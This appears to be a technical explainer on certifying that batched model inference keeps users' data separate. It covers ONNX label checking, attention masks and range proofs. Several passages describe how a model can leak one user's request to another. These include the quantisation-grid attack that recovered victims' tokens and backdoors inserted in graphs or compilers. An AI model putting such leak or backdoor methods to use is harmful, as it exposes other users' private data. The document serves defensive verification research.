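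Now suppose the graph adds the two rows, which gives (12, 4). Each number combines ⟨1, 1⟩ with ⟨2, 2⟩, so its label is ⟨1, 2⟩. The mixed sum is harmless if the graph never uses it, because only the labels at the outputs count. If the graph subtracts the sum from each row, both users' outputs have the label ⟨1, 2⟩, and the checker flags the model.

The checker would also flag the model if the graph multiplied the sum by a constant zero before subtracting it. This false alarm would occur because the rule for multiplication ignores the constant's value.

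Finally, suppose the graph takes the result of the matrix product and applies `Gather`, which selects rows by number. ONNX counts from zero, so Ann's row is row 0 and Ben's is row 1. Whatever row comes first goes to Ann:

| First row selected | Ann receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Always row 0 | (2, 0) | ⟨1, 1⟩ |
| Always row 1 | (10, 4) | ⟨2, 2⟩ |
| Row 0 or 1 at random | (2, 0) or (10, 4) | ⟨1, 2⟩, with the random flag |
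| Row 0 or 1, depending on Ben's data | (2, 0) or (10, 4) | ⟨1, 2⟩ |

Küchler and colleagues describe the rule for `Gather` only as a custom one, but any sound rule must exclude ⟨1, 1⟩ in the last three cases. When the graph always selects row 1, Ann's output has a single label, but that label is Ben's. A check for mixed labels alone would miss this, so the checker compares each output's label with the one it should have.

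When Ben's data determines which row is selected, his label has to be included even if every candidate row belongs to Ann. If Ann's row 0 contains "yes" and her row 1 contains "no", she learns something about Ben from which one she receives.

The checker needs the random flag because a random row number depends on no user, so its smallest and largest user numbers are the same as a constant's. Without the flag, the rule might treat the row number as fixed. If it happened to be 0 during the analysis, the checker could certify a graph that sends Ann her own answer on one run and Ben's on another. The flag makes later rules allow for every value the number could take. The flag alone doesn't make a model unsafe. If the graph adds random noise to Ann's row, the result has the label ({random}, 1, 1), so Ann is the only user who can influence it.

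### What 1,680 model files contained

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a group on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In May 2025 the group had 546 repositories. They excluded 27 because of their licences, leaving 519. Many repositories hold the same network in several number formats, so they kept only the versions with 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers. This left 1,680 files, about a terabyte in total.

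The checker proved that 361 of these files keep batch entries apart, and it found leaks in 269. The remaining 1,050, five in every eight, got no verdict. A file could drop out for any of these reasons:

- It failed ONNX's own check for valid models.
- The size of some tensor remained unknown after the researchers had fixed the sizes of the inputs.
- The model did not process requests in batches, so the question did not arise.
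- The checker had no rule for one of the model's operators.

A missing rule therefore reduces the number of models that the checker can certify, but doesn't lead to wrong certificates.

The leaks came from `DynamicQuantizeLinear`, an ordinary optimisation that breaks isolation by making the whole batch share one quantisation grid. Küchler and colleagues describe these leaks as unintended, so they were not a planted backdoor.

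More than two in five of the 630 files with a verdict leaked. This proportion is not a reliable estimate for deployed models, because the files come from one collection and several may be versions of the same network. An 8-bit version may leak while the 16-bit version of the same model passes.

The results also depend on some guesses about how each model is meant to run. The checker needs a definite batch size and text length, which many graphs leave open, and it must be told which dimension of each tensor separates the users. There were so many files that the researchers chose defaults based on the names of the inputs and checked special cases by hand. They argue that this is less of a problem in practice, because engineers who deploy a model have to know its settings.

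Even the largest models took less than 30 minutes each to check on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. Leaking models took longer because the checker wrote more to its logs. Since the analysis runs before the model goes into service, it doesn't slow down any requests.

The files averaged about 0.6 gigabytes, which is small by current standards. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks and defences, calls for graph analysis that can handle language models with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, one such model would take up as much space as all the files in this experiment combined. All weights are neutral, so they don't each need a separate label, but the published timings don't show how the checker would perform on a model that large.

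### Can an attacker use the quantisation leak?

Küchler and colleagues thought the leaks they found might be difficult to exploit. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the first study, demonstrated an attack under favourable conditions.

In Foerster and colleagues' main experiment, each batch contained one request from the attacker and one from the victim. The victim's numbers affected the shared grid, which slightly changed the attacker's output. The attacker had a copy of the model, so they could try possible words for the victim's text and see which one produced the same change. The experiment used three small language models, the largest with 135 million weights, and secret texts of up to 20 tokens. Between 99.6% and 100% of the recovered tokens were correct.

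These percentages count only the attempts that finished within four hours. With the smallest model, which specialises in children's stories, all 100 attempts on such stories finished, but only 12 of 100 on encyclopaedia text did. With the two larger models, 96 and 88 of 100 attempts on the encyclopaedia text finished. Attempts finish sooner when the model predicts that kind of text well, because the attack tries likely words first.

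The attack also worked on networks that recognise handwritten digits, identifying the victim's exact image in 58 of 60 trials, if the attacker had a collection of images that included it. Otherwise, the attacker could identify the digit only 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

A commercial service would be harder to attack. Foerster and colleagues sent the same request 20 times to a language model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, and asked for no randomness. The reported probabilities still varied, and such variation can hide the small changes that the attack relies on. But this noise does not prove that users are isolated, since nobody designed it to hide anything.

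Giving each token its own grid removes the leak and can be faster on a GPU, because the processors don't have to compare numbers across the whole batch. Foerster and colleagues report that most systems for serving language models already use a separate grid per token for 8-bit integers. But vLLM, one widely used system, shared one grid across the batch by default when converting to 8-bit floating-point numbers at run time. The standard dynamic quantisation function in ONNX Runtime, software that executes ONNX graphs, also shared one grid across the batch.

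### What the certificate takes for granted

A certificate is reliable only if the propagation rules are correct. For example, if the rule for a sum over the batch combined labels along the wrong dimension, the checker would certify a model that adds Ann's and Ben's numbers together. Küchler and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and report no independent check of them. They say that covering every ONNX operator is difficult because the field changes quickly. Each new operator also adds a rule that users of the checker have to trust.

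Other researchers check such rules against the code they describe. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) also uses handwritten rules, in this case for GPU kernels, but checks them for missing flows with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) calls writing rules by hand "tedious and potentially unsound". Instead, a language model proposes a rule for a library function, and a separate algorithm tries to prove that the function has no other flows. If the algorithm is sound, a mistake by the language model can waste time but can't produce a wrong certificate. The method is for ordinary programs, but the same approach could work for ONNX operators.

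The neutral label for weights is justified as long as the weights stay the same from one request to the next. With this label, the rules for sums and products ignore the weights' values, so the result still holds if someone retrains the network without changing the graph or the constants that select positions. But the label doesn't show where a weight came from. If a company trains a model on Ben's old conversations and the model repeats one of them to Ann, the certificate remains correct, because it covers only requests that share a batch. The certificate also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights that changes the answer to a user's own request.

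The certificate from Küchler and colleagues assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, yet they list compilation among the stages where an attacker could insert a backdoor. They cite a demonstration by Clifford and colleagues in which a compiler turns a harmless model into a malicious one. The certificate would miss such a backdoor because the check happens before compilation. Küchler and colleagues argue that the graph is still the most important place to look, because tampering with one model is easier than breaking into shared infrastructure and less likely to be noticed. They also call for similar proofs at later stages.

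A similar problem arises earlier, because developers often write a network in PyTorch or another framework and then convert it to ONNX. If the server runs the original version, the certificate for the ONNX graph applies to it only when the conversion preserved every path between users.

The checker also requires tensor sizes that don't depend on anyone's data. The output shape of an operator such as `NonZero` depends on its input values, so the checker can't build a shadow tensor of the right shape in advance. Küchler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle models with such operators, or models that choose which operators to execute as they run, and leave both to future work.

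Their method relies on the simple control flow of model graphs, but proof is sometimes possible for ordinary compiled programs too. *Wanilla* (2025) presents a sound, automatic analysis that can prove noninterference for programs in WebAssembly, a compiled format that web browsers can run. It combines labels with an analysis of which values can occur at each point in a program. Similar techniques might extend certification to graphs with branches, though with more false alarms.

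Finally, each certificate covers one fixed set of input sizes. Suppose a graph joins all requests into one long list of tokens and gives each group of 128 consecutive tokens a common scale. If Ann and Ben each send 128 tokens, every group contains only one person's data, and the checker certifies the model. If each sends 100, the first group contains all of Ann's tokens and 28 of Ben's, so they share a scale. An attacker could build a backdoor that works only at certain sizes. Küchler and colleagues therefore say engineers must check every variant they deploy.

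The number of variants depends on the server. A server that accepts any batch of 1 to 32 requests and any length from 1 to 4,096 tokens has 131,072 combinations. At half an hour each, about the longest time in the experiment, checking them one after another would take seven and a half years. If the server pads requests with dummy tokens to one of six lengths and uses four batch sizes, there are 24 combinations, and the checks take at most 12 hours. To cover every size with a single proof, the analysis would have to treat the batch size as an unknown, as the Omega test does with the length of a loop.

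## Can tensor dimensions and network structure alone prove independence?

The checker of Küchler and colleagues gives every number its own label, so each certificate holds for only one set of tensor sizes. A coarser analysis identifies only which dimension of each tensor, if any, keeps the requests apart. The result is usually the same for a batch of 2 and a batch of 32, so one proof can cover both.

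### One fact per tensor

For each tensor, the analysis records one of these facts:

- Shared: no request influences the tensor. Weights are shared.
- Separate along dimension d: the tensor has one slice per request along d, and only request b can influence slice b.
- Mixed: the analysis can't show that the tensor is shared or separate.

A table with one row per request starts out separate along its first dimension. Each operator then needs a rule:

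| Operator | The result stays separate if | An example that mixes requests |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise step, such as addition | each input is shared or has the batch in the same dimension | adding a row of everyone's numbers to a column of them |
| Matrix product | it sums over another dimension, and the other factor is shared or has a matching batch dimension | multiplying a table by its own transpose |
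| Reduction, such as a sum or maximum | it runs over another dimension | the mean over the batch |
| Transpose | always, though the batch may move to another dimension | none |
| Reshape | each request's numbers still fill exactly one slice | cutting two rows of three numbers into three rows of two |

If all inputs are shared, so is the result, and if any input is mixed, the result is too.

The first two examples show that requests can mix even if no step sums over them. If Ann's number is 1 and Ben's is 3, adding the row (1, 3) to a column with the same numbers gives a table with rows (2, 4) and (4, 6). Both 4s are the sum of Ann's and Ben's numbers. Similarly, when a program multiplies a table by its own transpose, the entry in row i and column j combines request i with request j.

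In every case the rules accept, the formula for slice b of the result contains only shared values and slice b of the inputs. By induction over the operators, slice b of the output depends only on request b.

### One attention layer, any batch size

Attention is the step in a language model that lets each token draw on other tokens in the same text. Suppose the input x has shape [B, S, D], for B requests of S tokens with D numbers per token. From each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another's key determine how much of the second token's value the first receives:

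1. q[b][s][h] = Σ_d x[b][s][d] · Wq[d][h], and likewise for k and v with their own weights. The sum runs over d and the weights are shared, so all three results are separate along the first dimension.
2. a[b][s][t] = Σ_h q[b][s][h] · k[b][t][h]. The program swaps the last two dimensions of k, then computes one matrix product per request. Both factors have the batch first, and so does the result.
3. p[b][s][t] = exp(a[b][s][t]) / Σ_u exp(a[b][s][u]). This step, called softmax, turns the scores into proportions. Its sum runs over the tokens of one text.
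4. z[b][s][h] = Σ_t p[b][s][t] · v[b][t][h]. This sum runs over tokens too.

Every formula has the same b on both sides, and none sums over b. The argument doesn't depend on the values of B or S, so it holds for every batch size and text length. For a model made entirely of such steps, one proof would replace the 131,072 checks in the earlier example.

Some programs instead join all requests into one long list of tokens, which leaves no batch dimension to follow. Step 2 then also computes scores between Ann's tokens and Ben's. A mask keeps the two apart by setting those scores to −∞, so the corresponding proportions are exp(−∞) = 0. The tensor's dimensions don't show which scores are masked, so a proof also has to use the contents of the mask.

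### How compilers use the same facts

Large models often need more memory than one chip has, so compilers split their tensors across several devices. Alabed, Samsikova and colleagues (2025), in *TOAST*, describe a tool that searches for fast ways to do this. It first names every dimension of every tensor, then merges the names of dimensions that it can split together. If a matrix product takes tensors with dimensions [d₁, d₂] and [c₁, c₂] and produces one with dimensions [a₁, a₂], the rules are

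a₁ = d₁, a₂ = c₂, d₂ = c₁.

One of their examples is a small network with two matrix products and an input of 256 rows. The name of the row dimension carries through to the output, so each device can process some of the rows without communicating with the others. This is also an argument for isolation, because if each device held one request and never received anything computed from another, Ben's request couldn't affect Ann's result.

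However, a shared name doesn't prove independence. The third rule, d₂ = c₁, concerns the dimension that the product sums over. Devices can also split this dimension, but each then has only part of the sum, so they must exchange and add their parts. An isolation check therefore has to distinguish dimensions that an operator keeps from those it sums over.

The analysis also has to detect when a dimension name appears twice in the same table. For example, multiplying a table with dimensions [S, T] by its transpose gives a table with dimensions [S, S]. Alabed and colleagues call this a sharding conflict, because the compiler has to choose which of the two S dimensions to split. Attention scores have this conflict in the token dimension, which is harmless within one person's text. If S were the batch dimension, the conflict would mean that the operator combines different requests.

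*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) contains a more direct proof. The paper presents Scepter, a tool for checking neural networks that generates programs to compute bounds on the values of a network's neurons. The tensors in these programs can be too large for a GPU's memory, so Scepter processes their rows in groups. The lemma that justifies this grouping also applies to batches, even though each row in Scepter belongs to a neuron rather than a user.

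For a group of rows R, let P_R(x) be the rows of x in R if x has one row per neuron, or the whole of x if it is shared. Each step f must have a restricted version f_R such that

P_R(f(y₁, …, yₖ)) = f_R(P_R(y₁), …, P_R(yₖ)).

That is, running the step and then keeping the rows in R gives the same result as keeping those rows first and then running the restricted step. Suppose every step in part of a program meets this condition, and the rest of the program reads only that part's row-by-row results and shared results computed once. Then, by the lemma, running this part on consecutive groups of rows and joining the results gives the same values as running it on all rows at once. The proof is by induction. Each group starts with the right rows, and the condition ensures that every step passes the right rows to the next.

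If Ann's row forms a group by itself, her output has the form H(x₁, W), where W is the shared inputs. This proves noninterference if W doesn't depend on Ben. But the lemma would still hold if W included a batch mean from an earlier part of the program, which could depend on Ben's data. A proof of isolation must therefore either start from the requests or show separately that no request influences W.

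A view is a tensor that shares another tensor's storage instead of copying it. If a program adds Ben's row to a view of the weights, Ann's next step reads the changed weights, even though Ben's row isn't one of that step's inputs. The lemma doesn't cover changes to inputs through views, so an analyst must first rewrite any in-place update as a step that produces a new value, and account for every other name for the same storage.

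The restricted steps may also need the original row numbers. Suppose a tensor repeats two source rows, so row 3 reads source row 1 (3 mod 2). A group containing only row 3 would wrongly read source row 0 if it renumbered its rows from zero.

Singh and colleagues state that they do not claim tensor dimensions alone are enough to track dependence, and they warn that a matching shape doesn't make an operator safe. For example, a table of four texts with four tokens each is still 4 × 4 after a transpose, but its rows now represent token positions instead of texts. The analysis must therefore account for what each operator does as well as the shapes it produces.

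BoxPoly, one of the methods that Scepter runs, can analyse an image more or less precisely depending on the other images in its batch. If a neuron's input could be either positive or negative for at least one image, BoxPoly analyses that neuron more closely for every image in the batch.

### When a reshape merges the batch with another dimension

Labeling every element of a tensor for 32 texts of 4,096 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token, requires 536,870,912 labels. The coarser analysis records one fact for the whole tensor but raises more false alarms.

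Attention layers usually run several copies of the steps above, called heads, in parallel. Programs often merge the batch and head dimensions so that one operator can process every head of every request. With two requests and two heads, positions 0 and 1 of the merged dimension belong to Ann, and positions 2 and 3 to Ben. Element-level labels show that their data is still separate. But the merged dimension no longer has one slice per request, so the simple reshape rule returns "mixed", even if the program later splits the dimension again.

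A better rule records how the request and head dimensions were merged. With N heads, head n of request b is at position N·b + n, so splitting the merged dimension into consecutive groups of N recovers the requests, however many there are.

More generally, suppose each request fills n consecutive positions and a reshape cuts the list into slices of length k. In a batch of two or more, every slice belongs to one request exactly when k divides n. If n = 4 and k = 2, Ann and Ben get two slices each. If n = 3 and k = 2, the middle slice contains Ann's last number and Ben's first. In the earlier example, groups of 128 tokens share a quantisation scale. A single proof can therefore cover every batch size when the text length is a multiple of 128. It can't do so for texts of 100 tokens, because some groups then contain tokens from two requests, and the shared scale lets one request affect the other.

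The rules above still raise some false alarms. If a program reverses the order of the batch and later reverses it back, they return "mixed" after the first reversal, even though element-level labels would track each request back to its original place. An analyst could use element-level labels for that part of the graph and the coarser rules elsewhere, but the labels would cover only the sizes checked.

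### Writing the model for one request

A programmer can also write the model so that one request has no way to refer to another. JAX and PyTorch, two widely used frameworks for neural networks, provide a function called `vmap` for this. The programmer writes a function for a single example, and `vmap` applies it to a whole batch:

```
def f(x):
    return relu(x @ W)

y = vmap(f)(xs)
```

Here `@` is the matrix product, `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero, and `xs` contains everyone's requests. The intended result is y[b] = f(xs[b]), so Ann's output depends only on her own request and the weights. Instead of calling `f` once per request, `vmap` replaces each operator with a version that handles the whole batch. The guarantee depends on those replacements being correct and on `f` having no other access to the batch. It can fail in several ways:

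- The function may use a value from outside, such as a batch mean that the program computed beforehand.
- JAX lets programmers name the mapped dimension and then sum over it from inside `f` with an operator called `psum`. This is useful for batch normalisation, but it connects the requests.
- The programmer may map over the wrong dimension. With four texts of four tokens, the shapes still match, so there may be no error message.
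- Both frameworks let programmers supply their own batched version of an operation, and a mistake there can mix requests.

Loops can also let one request delay another. In JAX, if the number of iterations depends on the data, a batched loop runs until every request has finished. Finished requests keep their values, so Ben's long loop delays Ann's answer without changing it. If Ben's loop never ends, Ann never receives an answer.

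### Connections that don't exist

The structure of a network can also separate parts of a single request. In an example from Singh and colleagues, seven inputs, x₀ to x₆, pass through two convolutions, with a step between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number a convolution produces is a weighted sum of three neighbouring numbers. Whatever the weights are, the first output, y₀, can therefore depend only on x₀ to x₄, not on x₅ or x₆. Each further convolution of this width adds two inputs that y₀ can depend on, so a deep network may have few or no inputs that can't influence y₀.

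Block-diagonal layers keep parts separate no matter how many are stacked. Each layer splits its input into (x₁, x₂) and outputs (x₁A, x₂B), with no weights connecting one half to the other. If each half has 512 numbers, the two blocks contain 524,288 weights, half as many as a full 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. Grouped convolutions do the same with channels, the separate features that a convolution computes at each position. Each output channel depends only on the input channels in its own group.

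A stack of these layers keeps the groups independent if every layer uses the same grouping and nothing between the layers mixes channels. Designers often shuffle the channels between layers because groups that never exchange information can make a network less accurate. Normalising over all channels also connects the groups.

The proof requires missing connections, not just weights that happen to be zero. Further training can make an ordinary zero weight nonzero. Even a weight fixed at zero can let the second half affect the first in floating-point arithmetic, where 0 × ∞ gives "not a number". If a number in the second half overflows to infinity, multiplying it by a stored zero can turn the first half's result into "not a number". A program that stores and multiplies only the blocks avoids this.

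### Modules that some users can't reach

Modular designs can also control which training data can influence a user's answers. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on all its repositories, but each employee is allowed to see only some of them. With 50 repositories, training a separate model for each possible combination would require 2⁵⁰ models, more than a quadrillion.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapted noninterference to this problem. They divide the training data D into domains and give each user an access policy a, which lists the domains that the user may draw on. Let M_D(a, x) be the distribution of outputs for request x from a model trained on D. Noninterference requires

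M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

for every request x and any two datasets D and D′ that agree on the domains in a. Changing a forbidden repository must therefore leave the employee's answers unchanged.

Their design freezes the weights of a model trained on public data. For each domain, they train a small add-on module, called an expert, on that domain's data alone. When a request arrives, the system chooses a few relevant experts from those the user may access and combines their outputs.

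How the system chooses experts matters as much as training them separately. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router learns from all the data, so forbidden data could affect which permitted experts it selects, even if the forbidden experts never run. Tiwari and colleagues instead choose experts by comparing the request with summaries of the accessible domains only. A faster version, which first groups domains into clusters, recomputes each cluster's centre for every request using only the accessible domains.

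They tested the design on GPT-2 and OPT, two old language models, with 50 Reddit communities and 79 code repositories standing in for restricted domains. On the Reddit data, access to a single domain reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by an average of 11.5% compared with the public model. Access to all 50 reduced it by 38%, compared with 48% for a model tuned on all the data without protection. On code, access to all domains reduced perplexity by 44–62%, compared with about 75% for the unprotected model. The design added at most 1.9% to the response time, but this required three GPUs to run three experts in parallel. It also needs a module for every domain, so treating each of a million users as a domain would require a million modules.

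Several projects in 2026 use modules to control what a model can do for different users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train removable modules for sensitive subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, in the same run as the rest of the model. They found that removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its data. In a test on children's stories, they scored each model by the share of normal training computation needed to match its prediction error. On one excluded topic, the model with the module removed scored 0.61, and a model never trained on the topic scored 0.65. Both scored 0.99 on a topic they kept.

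Roland and colleagues measured separation but did not prove noninterference. When they train on sensitive data, they also update the shared part of the network with a set probability, which was 50% in the test with virology and cybersecurity. Setting this probability to zero would not remove every path, because a sensitive module is active on some batches of general data, and its output affects how training changes the shared weights.

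In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) freeze the public model and train extra experts that only authorised requests can use. A trusted part of the system checks each request and, if it lacks valid authorisation, excludes the private experts before the router chooses. No private expert ran in any of the 96 test cases without valid authorisation, including some batched with authorised requests. Because the public weights stay frozen, training the private experts can't have changed the path that unauthorised requests use. This doesn't show that the public model lacks the private experts' abilities.

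It also did not ensure identical text. On one benchmark, 99 of 100 answers to unauthorised requests differed from those of the original public model. Huang and Singh had run that model separately, and they note that separate batched runs can introduce numerical or scheduling differences.

A combination of safe modules needs its own proof. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026), which also proposes to control access within one set of weights, notes that combining systems doesn't always preserve noninterference. In the earlier coin-flip example, Ann could work out Ben's bit only if she received both outputs, so two modules that supplied one output each would be safe alone but not together. The batch rules above would detect this because they track Ben's bit into Ann's result.

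## Can independence be proved when a path connects the two parts?

A path from Ben's input to Ann's output means that his input might influence her output, but the values computed along the path may still prevent it. A common example is the mask that separates requests in one long list of tokens. An analysis that looks only at connections cannot rule out influence along any path that the mask blocks. To certify the model, the analysis must also use facts about values, such as the contents of the mask or the range of a number.

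### How a mask keeps packed texts apart

Developers pack several texts into one sequence because padding short texts wastes computation. Suppose Ben's tokens b₁ and b₂ come first, followed by Ann's tokens a₁ and a₂. A language model that writes from left to right has a causal mask, which stops each token from reading later ones. On its own, this mask would let Ann's tokens read Ben's. A document mask also blocks tokens from other texts:

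| Reader | b₁ | b₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | reads | blocked (later) | blocked (other text) | blocked (other text) |
| b₂ | reads | reads | blocked (other text) | blocked (other text) |
| a₁ | blocked (other text) | blocked (other text) | reads | blocked (later) |
| a₂ | blocked (other text) | blocked (other text) | reads | reads |

*Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) proposed applying a document mask to the attention scores just before softmax. Other programs at the time separated the texts again and ran attention on each one. Recent models still use document masks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training sequences of 16K tokens in which each token attends only to its own document. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) applies a document mask in a model that reconstructs whole blocks of text using context from both directions.

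Ordinary label propagation raises a false alarm here. The new value for a₁ is Σ_t p[a₁][t] · v[t], a sum over all four tokens, so its label includes Ben. Rules that know the mask is constant can remove the alarm:

1. Where the mask blocks a score, the program replaces the score with the constant −∞. The result has the neutral label, whatever label the score had.
2. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly 0, as long as the row contains at least one ordinary score. This weight is neutral too.
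3. Zero times Ben's value is 0, so the product is also neutral.
4. Adding this zero to Ann's terms leaves only Ann's label.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) reaches the same conclusion from the formula. If the mask blocks input j for output i, output i doesn't depend on input j and equals the result of running attention on only the unblocked inputs.

A model has many attention layers, so the proof must also account for information that passes between tokens over several layers. If each token can attend only to itself and the token before it, its reach still grows with every layer, as in a stack of convolutions. With a causal or document mask, extra layers don't extend a token's reach. Under a document mask, for example, a token attends only to tokens in its own text, and those tokens attend only to the same text, so information from another text can't reach it through any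 number of layers. One check of the mask therefore covers any depth, provided that the operators between the attention layers process each token separately.

Texts packed together can also affect each other through paths the mask doesn't block. If the program numbers positions from the start of the packed sequence, the position of Ann's first token depends on the length of Ben's text. Beam's developers avoid this by restarting the numbering at each document. In training, if a program gives every packed sequence equal weight, the weight of each text depends on how many others share its sequence. *Efficient Sequence Packing* describes a correction for this.

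The rules above need a mask that the analysis can read in advance, but a server that packs requests as they arrive has to build the mask at run time. One option is to label each token with the number of its text and let one token read another only when their numbers match. If Ann's tokens always have number 1 and Ben's always have number 2, the numbers never match, wherever the boundary between the two texts falls. The proof then assumes that the server numbers the tokens correctly.

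### When a masked value gets through

A masked weight of zero, like a stored zero in a weight matrix, doesn't stop infinity or NaN ("not a number"), because zero times either gives NaN. If one of Ben's values overflows to infinity, the resulting NaN passes through the sum into Ann's result. This ruins her answer and reveals to her that something in Ben's computation overflowed.

Sadek and Yilmaz (2026), in *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation*, compared five ways of masking in a small attention step that averages the rows of a table. In their first test, the table had three real rows, for which the correct output is (2.06, 1.35), and they appended two masked rows filled with either zeros or NaN. They also tried a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), both masked.

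| What the program does to masked rows | Zeros appended | NaN appended | Every row masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets only the values to 0 | (1.36, 0.89) | (1.36, 0.89) | (0, 0) |
| Sets only the scores to −∞ | correct | NaN | NaN |
| Sets only the scores to −10⁹ | correct | NaN | (2, 3) |
| Sets the scores to −∞ and the values to 0 | correct | correct | NaN |
| Sets the weights and values to 0 and avoids dividing by 0 | correct | correct | (0, 0) |

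Setting only a masked row's values to 0 fails because the row still gets a share of the weight. For example, the values 2 and 6 with equal scores should average 4. Adding two masked rows with the same scores and values of 0 lowers the average to 8/4 = 2.

The last column covers the case where every row is masked. With −10⁹, both rows get a weight of one half, so the output is their mean, (2, 3), which depends on their contents. With −∞, the output is NaN whatever the rows contain, so it is useless but carries no information about them.

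Adding a finite constant to the masked scores, instead of replacing them, can let even more information through. Suppose a row has only two scores, 2 and 1, both masked, and the program adds −10,000 to each. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the constant cancels and the weights are e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27, the same as with no mask. This can't happen in a row where the token can always read itself, but it can happen for padding tokens or empty texts.

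Sadek and Yilmaz proved noninterference for the masked rows under the method that sets both weights and values to 0: two tables give the same output whenever their unmasked rows agree. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof for any number of rows and columns. They also linked the theorem to a JAX program, but only for tables of 3 × 2 and 5 × 2.

Sadek and Yilmaz's theorem concerns real numbers, which include neither infinity nor NaN, so their evidence about NaN comes from tests. They also assume that the software that translates the JAX program into Lean's language is correct. Practical programs usually subtract the largest score before computing exponentials, to avoid overflow. Sadek and Yilmaz tested a version that does this but did not certify it, because it uses −∞.

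### Proving that a number stays in range

Suppose Ann's output is y = x + max(0, z − 5), where x is Ann's number and z is Ben's. There is a path from z to y. If z always lies between 0 and 1, though, the path carries nothing:

1. z is in [0, 1].
2. z − 5 is in [−5, −4].
3. max(0, z − 5) is in [0, 0], so it is the constant 0.
4. y = x + 0, which depends only on Ann.

This is abstract interpretation, which replaces each number with a description of all the values it could take. The description may include impossible values, but it must include every possible one, so the analysis, unlike testing, can't miss a trigger value within the stated range. When the lower and upper bounds of a result are equal, the analysis can give that result a neutral label. If z could be as large as 6, the upper bound of the maximum would be 1, and the analysis would return "maybe".

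Interval arithmetic discards the relationships between numbers. Let p = z and q = z + 0.5, and suppose Ann receives x + max(0, p − q). Since p − q is always −0.5, Ben has no influence. But p lies in [0, 1] and q in [0.5, 1.5], so interval arithmetic puts p − q in [−1.5, 0.5], which includes positive numbers. An analysis that keeps the formulas in z cancels the two copies of z and finds that p − q is −0.5.

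Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, explain that bounds written as formulas in other neurons are tighter than intervals but take more computation. They built a tool that turns a description of such an analysis into a program, and used it to run eight methods on 32 networks. Scepter, the tool that bounds neurons in groups of rows, extends such analyses to tensors that don't fit in a GPU's memory.

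Ranges can also show whether a finite mask constant is large enough. Suppose every score lies between −S and S, each row has at least one unmasked score, and the program adds −K to the masked ones. The largest score in the row is then at least −S, and a masked score is at most S − K. After the program subtracts the largest score, the masked score is at most 2S − K. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to exactly 0. The mask therefore gives a weight of exactly zero if

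K > 2S + 104.

With K = 10,000, this allows scores of up to 4,947 in size.

An analyst can derive a bound on S from the model's normalization and weights. Many models rescale each token's D numbers before attention so that their length as a vector is at most √D, which is 64 if D = 4,096. If the query and key matrices can each at most double a vector's length, queries and keys have a length of at most 128, and their dot product is at most 128² = 16,384. Attention usually divides this by the square root of the head size. With a head size of 128, the largest possible score is about 1,448, well within the limit. The analyst has to use the actual weights to compute how much each matrix can lengthen a vector, so further training can invalidate the proof. The proof also requires the values to be finite.

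### Two copies with one input changed

Where neither labels nor ranges can close a path, an analyst can compare two runs by self-composition. But bounding each copy separately ignores what the copies share. Suppose Ann's output is y = a + 0.1 · max(0, b), with Ann's number a and Ben's number b both between 0 and 1. Each copy's output lies between 0 and 1.1, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1.1. If Ben's number is b in one copy and b′ in the other, while a is the same in both, then a cancels and the difference is 0.1 · (max(0, b) − max(0, b′)), which is never larger than 0.1.

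Verifiers for neural networks therefore bound the difference between the copies layer by layer. In a layer that multiplies by fixed weights, the output difference is the input difference times the same weights, and added constants cancel. The operation max(0, x), called a ReLU, never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. If its input is 0.4 larger in one copy than in the other, its output is between 0 and 0.4 larger. If both inputs are negative, both outputs are 0, so the difference is 0 too.

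Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use such bounds to check a property called global robustness. For all inputs x and x′ in a given region, if no input number changes by more than ε, the chosen output N must not change by more than δ:

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε implies |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ.

An analyst could measure Ben's influence on Ann, δ, by holding Ann's numbers fixed and varying Ben's over their whole range. Noninterference means that δ = 0.

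When the bounds are too loose to settle a problem, Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, splits it into two cases, one where a chosen neuron's value is larger in the first copy and one where it is larger in the second. Each case gives tighter bounds, and SABRE can split a case again if needed. It can't settle every problem, because the bounds within each case remain approximate.

The tests of SABRE used 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN, an earlier method without splitting, settled 115. SABRE settled another 204 within time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours, bringing the total to 39%. Splitting on a difference worked better than splitting on the value of a neuron in one copy for four of the five sets of problems, but worse for the fifth, a set of small photographs. In the image problems, the two inputs could differ by at most 3/256 per pixel. Another person's request can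 change completely, so bounding its influence would be much harder.

A proof that influence stays below a bound can be enough to show that it can't change a decision. If Ben can change each of a classifier's scores by at most 0.1, and the winning score leads by more than 0.2, he can't change the winner. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* gives such a bound for one type of attention, limiting how much its output can change for a given change in its input. The paper also shows that a mask can tighten the bound, because only unblocked inputs count.

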